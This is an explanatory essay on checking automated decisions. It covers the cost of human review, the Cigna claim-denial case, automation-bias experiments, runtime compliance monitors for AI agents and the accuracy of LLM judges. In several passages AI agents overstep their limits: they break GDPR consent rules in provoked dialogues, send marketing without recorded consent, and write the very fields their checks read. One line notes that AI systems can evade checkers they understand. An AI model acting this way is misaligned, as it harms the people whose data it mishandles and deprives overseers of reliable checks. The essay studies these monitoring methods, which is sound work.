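Appeals are more useful for finding faults than for measuring the error rate, because a single wrong decision can expose a fault that affects many people. In one of the inspectors' cases, an insurer refused to pay for radiation therapy because its system had misread the dates of an authorization. The provider disputed the refusal and sent a screenshot, and the insurer paid and corrected the system. In another case, the inspectors' own request for data led an insurer to a programming error that may have affected 163 other payment requests.

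### Buying some of the missing answers

The lender could approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. Suppose it picks 1,000 of the 300,000 at random and lends each €10,000. If 200 default and cost it €6,000 each, and 800 repay and earn it €800 each, the lender loses €560,000 on the experiment.

It would also show how harsh the outcome test is. If 80% of these borrowers repay, about 240,000 of the 300,000 refused applicants would probably have repaid too, so judged by outcome, all of those refusals were wrong. But with these amounts, the lender loses money on any group in which more than about 12% default, so refusing the whole group was still a sensible policy.

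The experiment also harms the 200 people who default, because they end up with debts and a damaged credit record that a refusal would have spared them. The lender could limit the experiment to people just below the cut-off and probably lose less, but it would learn nothing about those far below it. With bail, the same experiment would mean releasing defendants whom a judge considers dangerous, which would put other people at risk. In other cases, approving a request doesn't reveal whether refusing it would have been wrong. If the online shop pays out a few refunds that its agent would have refused, it still doesn't know whether the parcels arrived.

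In a blind second decision, a loan officer decides the case from the same file without seeing the system's answer. This puts nobody at risk of a bad loan. At half an hour per file and €60 an hour, checking 1,000 files would cost €30,000, and checking all one million would cost €30 million. Applicants lose a little privacy because another person reads their payslips, but some may get a wrongful refusal reversed.

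The loan officer makes mistakes too. Say the system is wrong on 10 of the 1,000 files and the officer is wrong on 5% of files, independently of the system. They will disagree on about 59 files, and the officer will be wrong on about 49 of those. A third reader or a panel can settle the disagreements for an additional fee, but nobody will notice the files on which the system and the officer make the same mistake.

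Waiting for outcomes costs the least, since the lender records repayments anyway, but people keep receiving faulty decisions in the meantime. If a software update doubles wrongful approvals from 5,000 to 10,000 a year, and defaults take a year to appear, the lender will have made 5,000 extra bad loans before the problem shows up in its repayment data. Those borrowers may be in debt by then. Waiting doesn't help people the lender wrongly refused, because it will never have repayment records for them.

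## Can people review every decision?

The lender could have a person review every decision the system makes. The reviewer would see the application, the system's answer and its stated reason, and would have ten minutes to decide whether to accept the answer. This is less work than deciding the case from scratch, which takes a loan officer half an hour.

### What full review costs

If a lender makes one million decisions a year, reviewing each for ten minutes takes about 167,000 hours. A reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year can check 9,600 decisions, so the lender needs about 104 reviewers. At €40 an hour, they cost about €6.7 million a year, or €6.67 per decision.

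Suppose the reviewers catch 70% of the wrong decisions. They will then correct 7,000 of the 10,000 and miss 3,000.

Whether this is worth the money depends on four numbers. Let *q* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong decision, *L* the loss that a correction avoids, and *c* the cost of one review. The lender pays *c* for every file but gains only if the decision is wrong and the reviewer notices, so the average gain per review is *q* × *d* × *L*. A review pays when

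*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

With *q* = 1%, *d* = 70% and *c* = €6.67, the loss has to exceed about €950. This threshold changes a lot with *q*, *d* and *c*.

| Chance of error | Share of errors caught | Loss at which a €6.67 review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | €190 |
| 1% | 70% | €950 |
| 1% | 30% | €2,220 |
| 0.1% | 70% | €9,520 |

A more accurate system therefore makes each review harder to justify. If the vendor reduced the error rate to 0.1%, the lender would still pay €6.7 million for full review, but its reviewers would find 700 errors instead of 7,000.

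The formula leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes. The system gets 990,000 decisions right, and if reviewers wrongly overturn just 1% of those, they create 9,900 new errors while correcting 7,000 old ones. The total number of errors would rise from 10,000 to 12,900. Review reduces errors only if reviewers wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.7% of the right decisions. The lender could ask a second person to confirm each proposed change. In this example, that would add 16,900 reviews and cost about €113,000.

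### When somebody else bears the loss

The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the lender reviews only its 300,000 refusals, 5,000 of which are wrong, at a cost of €2 million. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors, the lender reverses 3,500 wrongful refusals. If it earns €400 on each of these loans, it gains €1.4 million, which is €600,000 less than the review costs.

Now suppose each of the 3,500 applicants would otherwise have paid another bank €1,000 more in interest. The review saves them €3.5 million in total, so it is clearly worthwhile overall, but the lender has no financial reason to pay for it. A law that requires review, or a fine for wrongful refusals, can change that. Complaints and appeals can too, if enough people make them.

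### When there are more cases than reviewers can read

Suppose the lender hires 50 reviewers instead of 104. At ten minutes per file, they can review about 1,315 of the 2,740 files that arrive each day. If every decision has to wait for its review, the backlog passes 42,000 files in a month, and someone who applies then will wait about a month for an answer. The lender is unlikely to accept that for long. It can let some decisions through without review or tell the reviewers to work faster, which leaves them less than five minutes per file.

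In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues that people can review every case only if the number of cases times the time each one needs does not exceed the available reviewer time. If the number of cases grows by a constant percentage each year and the staff does not grow, there will eventually be too few reviewers, however many there were at the start. With growth of 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortage by 2.6 years. The model describes fields where anyone can submit something, such as patent offices, and Naito has not calibrated it on real institutions. The Japan Patent Office did see a sudden increase in December 2025, when it received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

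Patents also provide some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research on examiners who get fewer hours for each application after US-style promotions. They then searched less and granted more patents, which were less often valid. Granting is the easy option for a patent examiner, as clicking "accept" is for somebody who reviews an AI system's decisions.

Reviewers can also use AI to do their reviewing. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) recounts a 404 Media report about contractors hired for their human judgement to grade the answers of OpenAI's models. Several lost the work because they used AI to do the grading.

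### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

American health insurance provides a well-documented case of review in name only. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim.

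Cigna's PXDX system compared each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer considered it acceptable. If there was no match, the software marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed off on such claims in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

The reasons were largely economic. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars under the usual process, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to deny them. PXDX made denials cheap enough that rejecting small claims saved money. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, so the saving would have disappeared if a doctor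 had properly reviewed each one.

A wrongful denial cost Cigna little unless the patient appealed, and in one document the company expected only 5% of patients to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied coverage for a $350 blood test as medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor reviewed the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

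Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. PXDX was more than a decade old and worked from a fixed list, so it is weak evidence about modern AI. In its answer to the lawsuit that followed, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX was even an "algorithm". But the human step would have had the same problem if a language model had selected the claims.

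Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case but allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interest. He allowed these claims in light of Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients rarely know how an insurer reached its decision, which makes such claims hard to prove.

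The two remaining named plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides agreed to in August, gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, so the central allegations are still unproven. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

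### Do reviewers catch errors when they do look?

Cigna's doctors did not open the files. The experiments below tested people who had the information in front of them, with mixed results.

The study closest to the lender's situation is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

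About a third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third got recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. The rest got them from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people more careful. They were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the biased, generic one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from causing discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed 55% of the recommendations. Someone choosing at random between two applicants would agree with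 the AI about half the time, so this figure does not indicate blind obedience.

This was an online task that paid a few euros, with no manager and no real applicant waiting. It also tested for bias across many choices, and such bias is harder to notice than a wrong income figure in one file.

In other experiments, researchers plant wrong advice in individual cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms and the AI's suggestion was deliberately wrong on 12. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

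*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a newer experiment with medical experts, found a much smaller effect. The experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. These switches corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger. The figures are purely descriptive because too few cases remained for the planned statistical tests.

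The two results are not directly comparable, because the 7% counts all assessments, including those where the AI was right, whereas the radiologists' figures show how they did when it was wrong. The second kind of figure is more useful for the lender because *d* is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The radiologists received wrong advice in 30% of cases. But the lender's reviewers would encounter a wrong decision in only one file in 100, or about one every two working days, and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see.

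In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labeled batches with different proportions of positive cases, the kind they were looking for. The rarer these cases were, the larger the share people missed. In one of the studies, when 10% of cases were positive, the average person missed 51.1% of them. If the lender's reviewers missed the same share, they would catch about 4,900 of the 10,000 wrong decisions, and the break-even loss would rise from €950 to about €1,360. Only 1% of the lender's decisions are wrong, so its reviewers could miss an even larger share, which would raise the break-even loss further.

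Assigning more reviewers to each file would not necessarily help. If three people each miss 51.1% of errors independently and the majority decides, the group misses about 52%. If the lender instead rechecked every file that at least one of the three flagged, the miss rate would fall to about 13% on the same assumption, but the cost would triple and there would be more false alarms.

The same research found that people raise fewer false alarms when positives are rare. This helps the lender somewhat, since reviewers could otherwise do more harm than good by overturning correct decisions. But a reviewer who has accepted 200 files in a row will raise very few false alarms simply because she has stopped looking for errors.

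After an error is noticed, someone still has to correct it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a review of payments in the main US food assistance programme, in which AI flags suspicious cases and staff correct them. When staff reviewed only flagged cases and corrected 60% of the real errors they received, instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. The same number met it when the AI's detection rate was reduced from 80% to 60%. In this model, at least, neglecting reviewers could cancel out the gains from better software.

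### What could make review work better

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two checks in a row protect well only if they fail on different cases, and that a person who has already read the AI's answer is no longer independent of it. Suppose the lender's reviewers miss 30% of randomly planted errors but 60% of the system's own errors, because its explanations sound plausible. Then 6,000 wrong decisions get through each year instead of the 3,000 one would expect from the planted errors. Ghanem's argument is theoretical and concerns software security, but it applies to any pair of checks.

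Experiments give only indirect support for having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimate first, and some still abandoned a right answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people identified something, saw an AI's advice and could then change their minds. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. Neither experiment shows how people would have done if they had seen the AI's answer first, so they can't establish how much the order helps. Recording a first judgement does let the lender count how often reviewers give up a right answer, but it takes longer because the reviewer has to decide the case herself. At half an hour per file instead of ten minutes, doing this for every decision would triple the cost of full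 review to about €20 million.

The cadets' result suggests that training or experience may help too, although cadets differ from the public in many other ways. They were about as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice.

Limiting caseloads directly addresses the problem of reviewers having only seconds per case. A maximum of 48 files in an eight-hour day gives the lender's reviewers ten minutes for each. The patent research supports such limits, and the pathologists' performance under time pressure supports them more weakly, but neither tested a cap. A cap also needs a rule for the files above it. If the lender's software automatically approves whatever the reviewers can't reach, the reviewers may do careful work while most decisions get no review. Naito proposes limiting intake by scoring submissions on countable features such as length and making those above the cap wait. In simulations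 with assumed inputs, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening supervision. However, waiting is itself a burden for loan applicants.

Seeded errors are cases the lender knows are wrong and places among the real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. They let the lender measure *d* instead of guessing it. If each of the 104 reviewers gets 100 seeded files a year, about two a week, the extra reading costs around €69,000, or 1% of the review budget. A reviewer who catches 70 of her 100 probably has a true catch rate between 60% and 78%. The lender must remove the seeded files before anyone receives a loan or a letter.

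*Counting the Bandages* (2026) used the method on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked short drafts of company results that contained planted errors and could look up a limited number of lines in the original accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The test did not directly measure human reviewers, but it shows that seeded errors can reveal differences in how thoroughly reviewers check. The lender's ordinary records may list 9,600 files as "reviewed" whether the reviewer checked one figure per file or nine.

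The accuracy of the measurement depends on which errors are planted. Reviewers will catch a missing income figure more easily than a plausible but outdated one, so a lender that plants obvious errors will overestimate its protection. Seeding can also affect the catch rate it is meant to measure. Planting 10,400 errors raises the share of wrong files from 1% to about 2%, which may make reviewers more alert. That would be a benefit as long as the seeding continues.

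Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the system without being penalised. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day prediction, a one-day difference would have been 5%. Even if staff are allowed to disagree with the algorithm, they can't do so often and still meet such a target.

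The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong label if this took extra effort. A lender whose software lets reviewers accept a decision with one click but requires a written justification for every change should therefore expect fewer corrections. Requiring a short reason for both would remove the difference but slow the work. In interviews and workshops after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so formal authority to override the AI may not be enough if the company prefers a particular answer.

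### Does mandatory review protect anyone?

Critics of mandatory oversight argue that it can make matters worse. Naito cites the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A person in that position is blamed for the machine's failure without having had real control over it. If the lender gives its reviewers 30 seconds per file and one of them accepts a discriminatory refusal, the lender can cite her signature and the vendor can cite the lender's oversight, while the applicant is no better off than without a review. He may be worse off if a court or regulator takes the signature as evidence that somebody considered his case.

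In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or adds to it. The Joint Research Centre's results lend this some support. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own policy design team, says the results suggest that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Defenders of review can answer that these failures come from badly designed review. The physicians who re-examined Medicare Advantage denials for US government inspectors found that 13% of the refused treatment requests met the coverage rules. The independent doctor who read van Terheyden's file saw what two Cigna doctors had missed. These reviewers had the medical records, enough time and no stake in upholding the denial. They were also reviewing cases already selected as denials or appeals, so wrong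 decisions were much more common than one in 100.

Both sides could accept Walter's test, and seeding errors is a cheap way to run it. If the lender's reviewers catch 70% of realistic seeded errors and rarely overturn right decisions, full review is expensive but protects applicants. If they catch 10%, the same €6.7 million pays for only 1,000 corrections, at €6,670 each. The lender would then do better to spend more time on fewer files, but it would need a way to choose them, perhaps with software.

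## Can software check every decision?

Reviewers could spend more time on each file if software first picked out the decisions most likely to be wrong. A checker is any software that passes or flags a decision. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of correct decisions it flags. The lender needs to know both, because a checker that flags every application has a sensitivity of 100% but leaves reviewers with just as many files to review.

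### Four kinds of checker

The simplest checker is a fixed rule applied to recorded fields. For the lender's 40% limit on debt payments, a few lines of code can recalculate the ratio for every application and flag any decision that doesn't match. This takes very little computation, even for a million decisions. But if the income figure in the database is out of date, the rule will repeat the system's mistake, because it uses the same figure.

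A monitor of event sequences checks the order of events. Suppose the lender uses an agent to collect documents, and the agent is allowed to send an applicant's bank statements to a credit bureau only after the applicant has consented. The log entry for the transfer looks the same whether or not the applicant had consented, so the monitor has to check for an earlier consent to detect a violation.

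A detector of unfamiliar inputs is useful when there is no reference answer to compare with. Trained models are most reliable on cases like those in their training data, so the detector flags new cases that differ greatly from that data. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues give the example of software that looks for polyps in medical images and finds fewer when the images come from a different hospital. At the lender, the detector might flag an applicant who had 14 employers last year.

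The detector flags unfamiliar cases, which aren't always the ones the model gets wrong. The model may be right about the applicant with 14 employers, and most of the 10,000 wrong decisions may concern people with ordinary files. The detector also needs testing. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest feeding it artificially altered inputs to see whether it flags them, which is easier than testing the model itself because the detector's output is only yes or no. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no new experiments. They caution that researchers don't yet fully understand how widely such detectors work.

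The fourth kind is an LLM judge, a language model that assesses the output of another AI system. The lender could give it the application and the refusal letter and ask whether the stated reason fits the application. The judge can attempt questions that are too vague for a fixed rule, such as whether an applicant has a "stable income". But its answer is an estimate, so the lender has to find out how often it is wrong.

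### From an agent's log to a verdict

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built an event monitor called C-Trace. It checks AI agents against four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, while they run:

1. The monitor records each step as one of six types of event: a user's message, the agent's reply, a call to another piece of software, the result of that call, a consent, or a request for erasure.
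2. It labels the event with the kinds of personal data it contains and the purpose it serves.
3. It checks the event against the log so far. Where processing depends on consent, the consent must come first. The purpose must be one that the organisation has declared. A call to other software may carry only the data that its purpose requires. After someone has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's identity.
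4. It lets the event through, removes the excess data, or blocks the event.

In one example, a customer tells a shopping agent that she agreed to marketing yesterday and asks it to sign her up. The agent tries to send a marketing email. Only the shop's consent form can create a consent event, and the log doesn't contain one, so the monitor blocks the email.

The researchers tested the monitor on four agents, one of which opens bank accounts. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions not to refuse requests. Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to provoke violations. Without a monitor, the bank agent broke the consent rule in all 100 dialogues that targeted it. Neither Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in single messages, nor a keyword filter prevented any of these violations. The keyword filter also blocked 98% of ordinary requests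 to the bank agent, because people opening an account have to give details such as an identity number.

C-Trace's weak point is the step that turns free text into labelled events. When the labels were correct, it caught every violation and raised no false alarms. This mostly confirms that the researchers programmed the four rules correctly, and they warn that it doesn't guarantee the same result in real use. When they randomly removed 10% of the data labels, C-Trace missed up to 12% of violations, depending on the agent and the rule. With half of the labels removed, it missed up to 60%. When they added wrong labels at a 10% rate, it raised false alarms on up to 16% of harmless dialogues.

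The rules are also open to dispute. Kahani and colleagues used an LLM judge to assess the unmonitored dialogues against the text of the GDPR. Its assessments agreed with 88% of the violations that the researchers' own test had found, but with only 71% of those about consent. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would check only how the agent handled personal data, so the lender's agent could obey all four rules while the lender wrongly refused an applicant.

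### Which requirements can code settle?

Before using these checkers, the lender has to decide which requirements to assign to code and which to a judge or a person. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether the firm met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement.

Rhodes (2026) uses this example in *Not Self-Decidable* and points out that the two mistakes have very different consequences. If the firm asks a language model to compare the dates, it wastes a little money. If it uses code to decide what is material, the code may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and the firm will have a record of compliance that nobody assessed.

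Rhodes tested whether language models can do this sorting themselves. The study used 832 conditions, including some from the EU's AI Act, from guidance by the US brokerage regulator FINRA, and from the rules of a credit agent already in use. Four models from three companies labelled each condition as one that code could settle or one that needed judgement. Repeating this with several versions of the instructions and rewordings of the conditions produced about 22,000 labels.

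Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. On clear cases, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 for each pair of models. On regulatory text, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. At least one of the four models disagreed with the others on 65% of the conditions from the AI Act.

No single model could be relied on as the cautious one, either. GPT-4o wrongly assigned code to check 1% of the conditions that needed judgement in regulatory text, but 71% of those in the credit agent's rules. All four models made this mistake more often on the credit agent's rules, probably because the rules mention fields such as "customer_consent_logged", which sound like something code can look up. But the agent fills in that field itself, so a check that reads it would only confirm what the agent recorded.

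More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did little to improve their accuracy. Given a decision procedure and worked examples, the models agreed on 71 conditions from regulatory text that they had disagreed about before, and were correct on 57.7% of them. Assigning all 71 to code would have been correct for 74.6%.

Rhodes proposes a two-stage remedy called COVER. First, all four models must classify a condition as one that code can settle. A model then writes the check, and COVER tests it on sample records. The check must read fields that the agent can't write, its result must change when those fields change in a relevant way, and it must give the same result when the record is reworded. A condition that fails any of these tests goes to a judge.

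Of the credit agent's 73 conditions, unanimous agreement alone assigned 41 to code, 7 of them wrongly. The full procedure assigned 20 to code, 3 of them wrongly. Its assignments to code were therefore only slightly more accurate (85% correct, compared with 83%), and it avoided 27% of the calls to a judge, compared with 56% for unanimous agreement alone. Rhodes had aimed to beat unanimity on accuracy while avoiding about as many calls, and reports that the procedure did not meet that goal.

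The study has several weaknesses. A language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, so the accuracy figures there partly measure agreement with another model. The kappa figures don't depend on those labels. When a person sorted 53 FINRA rules instead, the models still agreed poorly with each other, at 0.34 to 0.48. However, they all leaned towards judgement, so the finding that they err in opposite directions didn't hold for whole rules. The agent-rule results all come from one credit agent, and GPT-4o's 71% is 17 of 24 conditions. The records used to test COVER were synthetic.

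The lender may also have an easier task than the one Rhodes describes. A specialist has to decide only once whether code can settle a condition, because the answer is the same for every applicant. If the lending policy contains 500 conditions and each takes her ten minutes, she can sort them all in about 83 hours and review them when the policy changes. Sorting is harder in the situation Rhodes has in mind, where an agent has to follow thousands of rules written by several regulators.

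### What happens when errors are rare

Suppose, using invented figures, that the lender has a checker that flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. Of the 10,000 wrong decisions a year, it flags 9,000 and misses 1,000. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 right decisions. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged decisions are therefore wrong.

The checker is mistaken about only one right decision in 20, but there are 99 times as many right decisions as wrong ones, so the false alarms outnumber the real errors. If *q* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

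*s* × *q* / (*s* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*))

The table keeps the sensitivity at 90% and changes the other two figures.

| Decisions that are wrong | False-positive rate | Flags per year | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18,900 | 48% | 2 |
| 1% | 5% | 58,500 | 15% | 6 |
| 1% | 20% | 207,000 | 4% | 22 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 50,850 | 2% | 5 |

The lender needs about six people, at €390,000 a year, to review the 58,500 flagged decisions at ten minutes each. Reviewing all one million decisions would take 104 people and cost €6.7 million. If the reviewers recognise 70% of the real errors among the flagged decisions, they correct 6,300, only 700 fewer than with full review. Reviewing only flagged decisions breaks even if each corrected error would have cost the lender about €62 on average, compared with about €950 for full review.

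With the checker, reviewers also wrongly overturn fewer right decisions. When they reviewed every file and wrongly overturned 1% of right decisions, the lender ended up with 12,900 errors. If they see only the flagged files and make this mistake at the same rate, they add 495 errors, and the total falls to about 4,200. The real figure would probably be higher, because a right decision that a checker has flagged may look more suspicious than an average one.

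Reviewers should spot errors more easily when 15% of their files contain one, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. But they may learn to dismiss the checker's alarms if five out of six are false. Nobody looks at the 941,500 decisions that the checker passed, including the 1,000 it should have flagged.

A more accurate system makes the flags less useful. In the last row of the table, the vendor has reduced the error rate to 0.1%, but the lender still has almost as many files to review, and only one in 56 of them contains an error. To keep the flags as useful as before, the lender would need a checker with about a tenth of the false-positive rate.

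### How accurate are LLM judges?

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, tested four LLM judges on a task with fairly clear right answers. A company used AI to turn questions about telecom customers into database queries, and an LLM judge decided whether each query matched its question. Nobody had checked the company's judge, GPT-4o mini, against human judgments, so two of the researchers labelled 234 question-query pairs themselves and considered 42 of them wrong.

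The table gives the results in the terms used here, along with the reported prices. The sensitivities of the last two judges are calculated from the scores Liu and colleagues published.

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 77% | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 4.7% | $1.30 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on the company's own hardware | about 72% | 3.7% | $0.10 |
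| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 64% | 1.6% | $30 |

GPT-4o mini's false-positive rate is higher here than it would be in normal use, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs it had flagged. On 200 random pairs, its agreement with people was still only moderate, with a kappa of 0.42, while Qwen and Opus scored 0.94 and 0.93. With only 42 wrong queries, the sensitivities could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

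Many of GPT-4o mini's false alarms came from one database column, which used the codes A to D, plus "E" for "other" and "z" for "not provided". The judge flagged queries for including invalid grades when their results contained an "E" or a "z", apparently because it treated only A to D as valid. When the researchers stopped including the results in its input, most of these false alarms disappeared, but the judge's sensitivity fell to about 40%. A judge at the lender could make a similar mistake with an unusual employment code.

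On this evidence, the 5% false-positive rate in the lender's example is plausible, but 90% sensitivity is optimistic. At GPT-5.4 mini's rates, the lender would get about 53,000 flags and miss roughly 3,600 errors instead of 1,000. Error rates may also vary by task. When the same judges checked queries from a public set of questions about financial data, the false-positive rate rose to 17% for GPT-5.4 mini and to 7.5% for Qwen and Opus. At 17%, the lender would have 168,300 false alarms a year and would need about 18 reviewers just to check them.

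GPT-4o mini did much better in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (Huang, Chew and colleagues, 2025), which compared how well 20 configurations of language models scored, from 0 to 100, how fully a set of software tests covered its requirements. GPT-4o mini was the most accurate, differing from the experts' scores by 6.1 points on average. GPT-5 with its most extensive reasoning was off by 6.2 points and cost 78 times as much. A judge that comes first on one task can be nearly useless on another, so the lender has to test any judge on its own loan files.

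People or AI systems that know what a checker looks for can evade it, so a checker that is good at catching accidental errors may be worse at catching deliberate ones.

### What does it cost to check everything?

Software is cheap compared with reviewers. Huang and colleagues found prices from $0.45 to $78.96 per 1,000 evaluations, which would come to between $450 and about $79,000 for the lender's million decisions. At the prices in the study by Liu and colleagues, the same number of checks would cost $100 to $30,000. These figures are rough. The token counts and prices that Liu and colleagues list for Opus work out to about $52 per 1,000 checks, not $30. Loan files may also be longer than database queries, and model prices change often.

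Even at $79,000, the judge would cost about 8 cents per decision, whereas a ten-minute review costs €6.67, so the lender's main expense is the time people spend reviewing flagged files. Each extra percentage point in the false-positive rate adds 9,900 files to review, or €66,000 a year. An expensive judge can pay for itself if it raises fewer false alarms than a cheap one and catches as many errors.

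The judge with the lowest listed price may also need more attempts. Huang and colleagues found that models returned a usable answer on the first attempt 85.4% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Most failures were badly formatted answers. GPT-4o mini's rate was 96.6%, so 34,000 of the lender's million decisions would need another attempt. The lender has to decide what its software does if the judge never gives a usable answer. Passing these decisions will let some errors through unchecked, while flagging them will give reviewers more to read.

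### Checking before a decision takes effect

To stop a wrong decision before the applicant hears about it, the lender has to hold every decision until it has been checked. Checking with code adds little delay, since C-Trace took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event. An LLM judge is much slower. Opus took 4.85 seconds per query in tests by Liu and colleagues, so checking the lender's 2,740 daily decisions one at a time would take about 3.7 hours.

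A five-second check makes little difference to someone waiting for a loan, but the delays can add up when an agent takes many actions. If the online shop's agent takes 12 actions in a conversation and a judge checks each one, the customer waits about a minute longer. The shop could use fixed rules for most actions and call the judge only before a refund, which is hard to reverse.

The wait for a person is longer. The lender's checker flags about 160 decisions a day, and if each has to wait for a reviewer, an application flagged on Friday evening may not get an answer until Monday. False alarms will cause about 85% of these waits. Because a loan is difficult to take back, the lender could hold flagged approvals until somebody has reviewed them, but send flagged refusals immediately and review them the next day. Some people would then receive a wrongful refusal and a correction soon afterwards.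 Whether that is better than waiting depends partly on how urgently they need the money.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

The lender might use a second judge to catch some of the 1,000 errors the first one misses. If the second judge also has 90% sensitivity and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it will flag 900 of them. If half of the 1,000 are errors that no language model can detect, it will flag only 450. In both cases, if its false alarms are independent of the first judge's, it adds about 47,000 of them, which cost more than €310,000 to review. Each additional error flagged therefore costs about €355 in the first case and about €700 in the second.

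The study by Rhodes is a reason to expect different models to make the same mistakes. When all four models said that code could settle a condition, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text but only 83% on the credit agent's rules. The models came from three companies, so buying the second judge from a different supplier would not necessarily have helped. Yorke found a similar problem among configurations of a single model.

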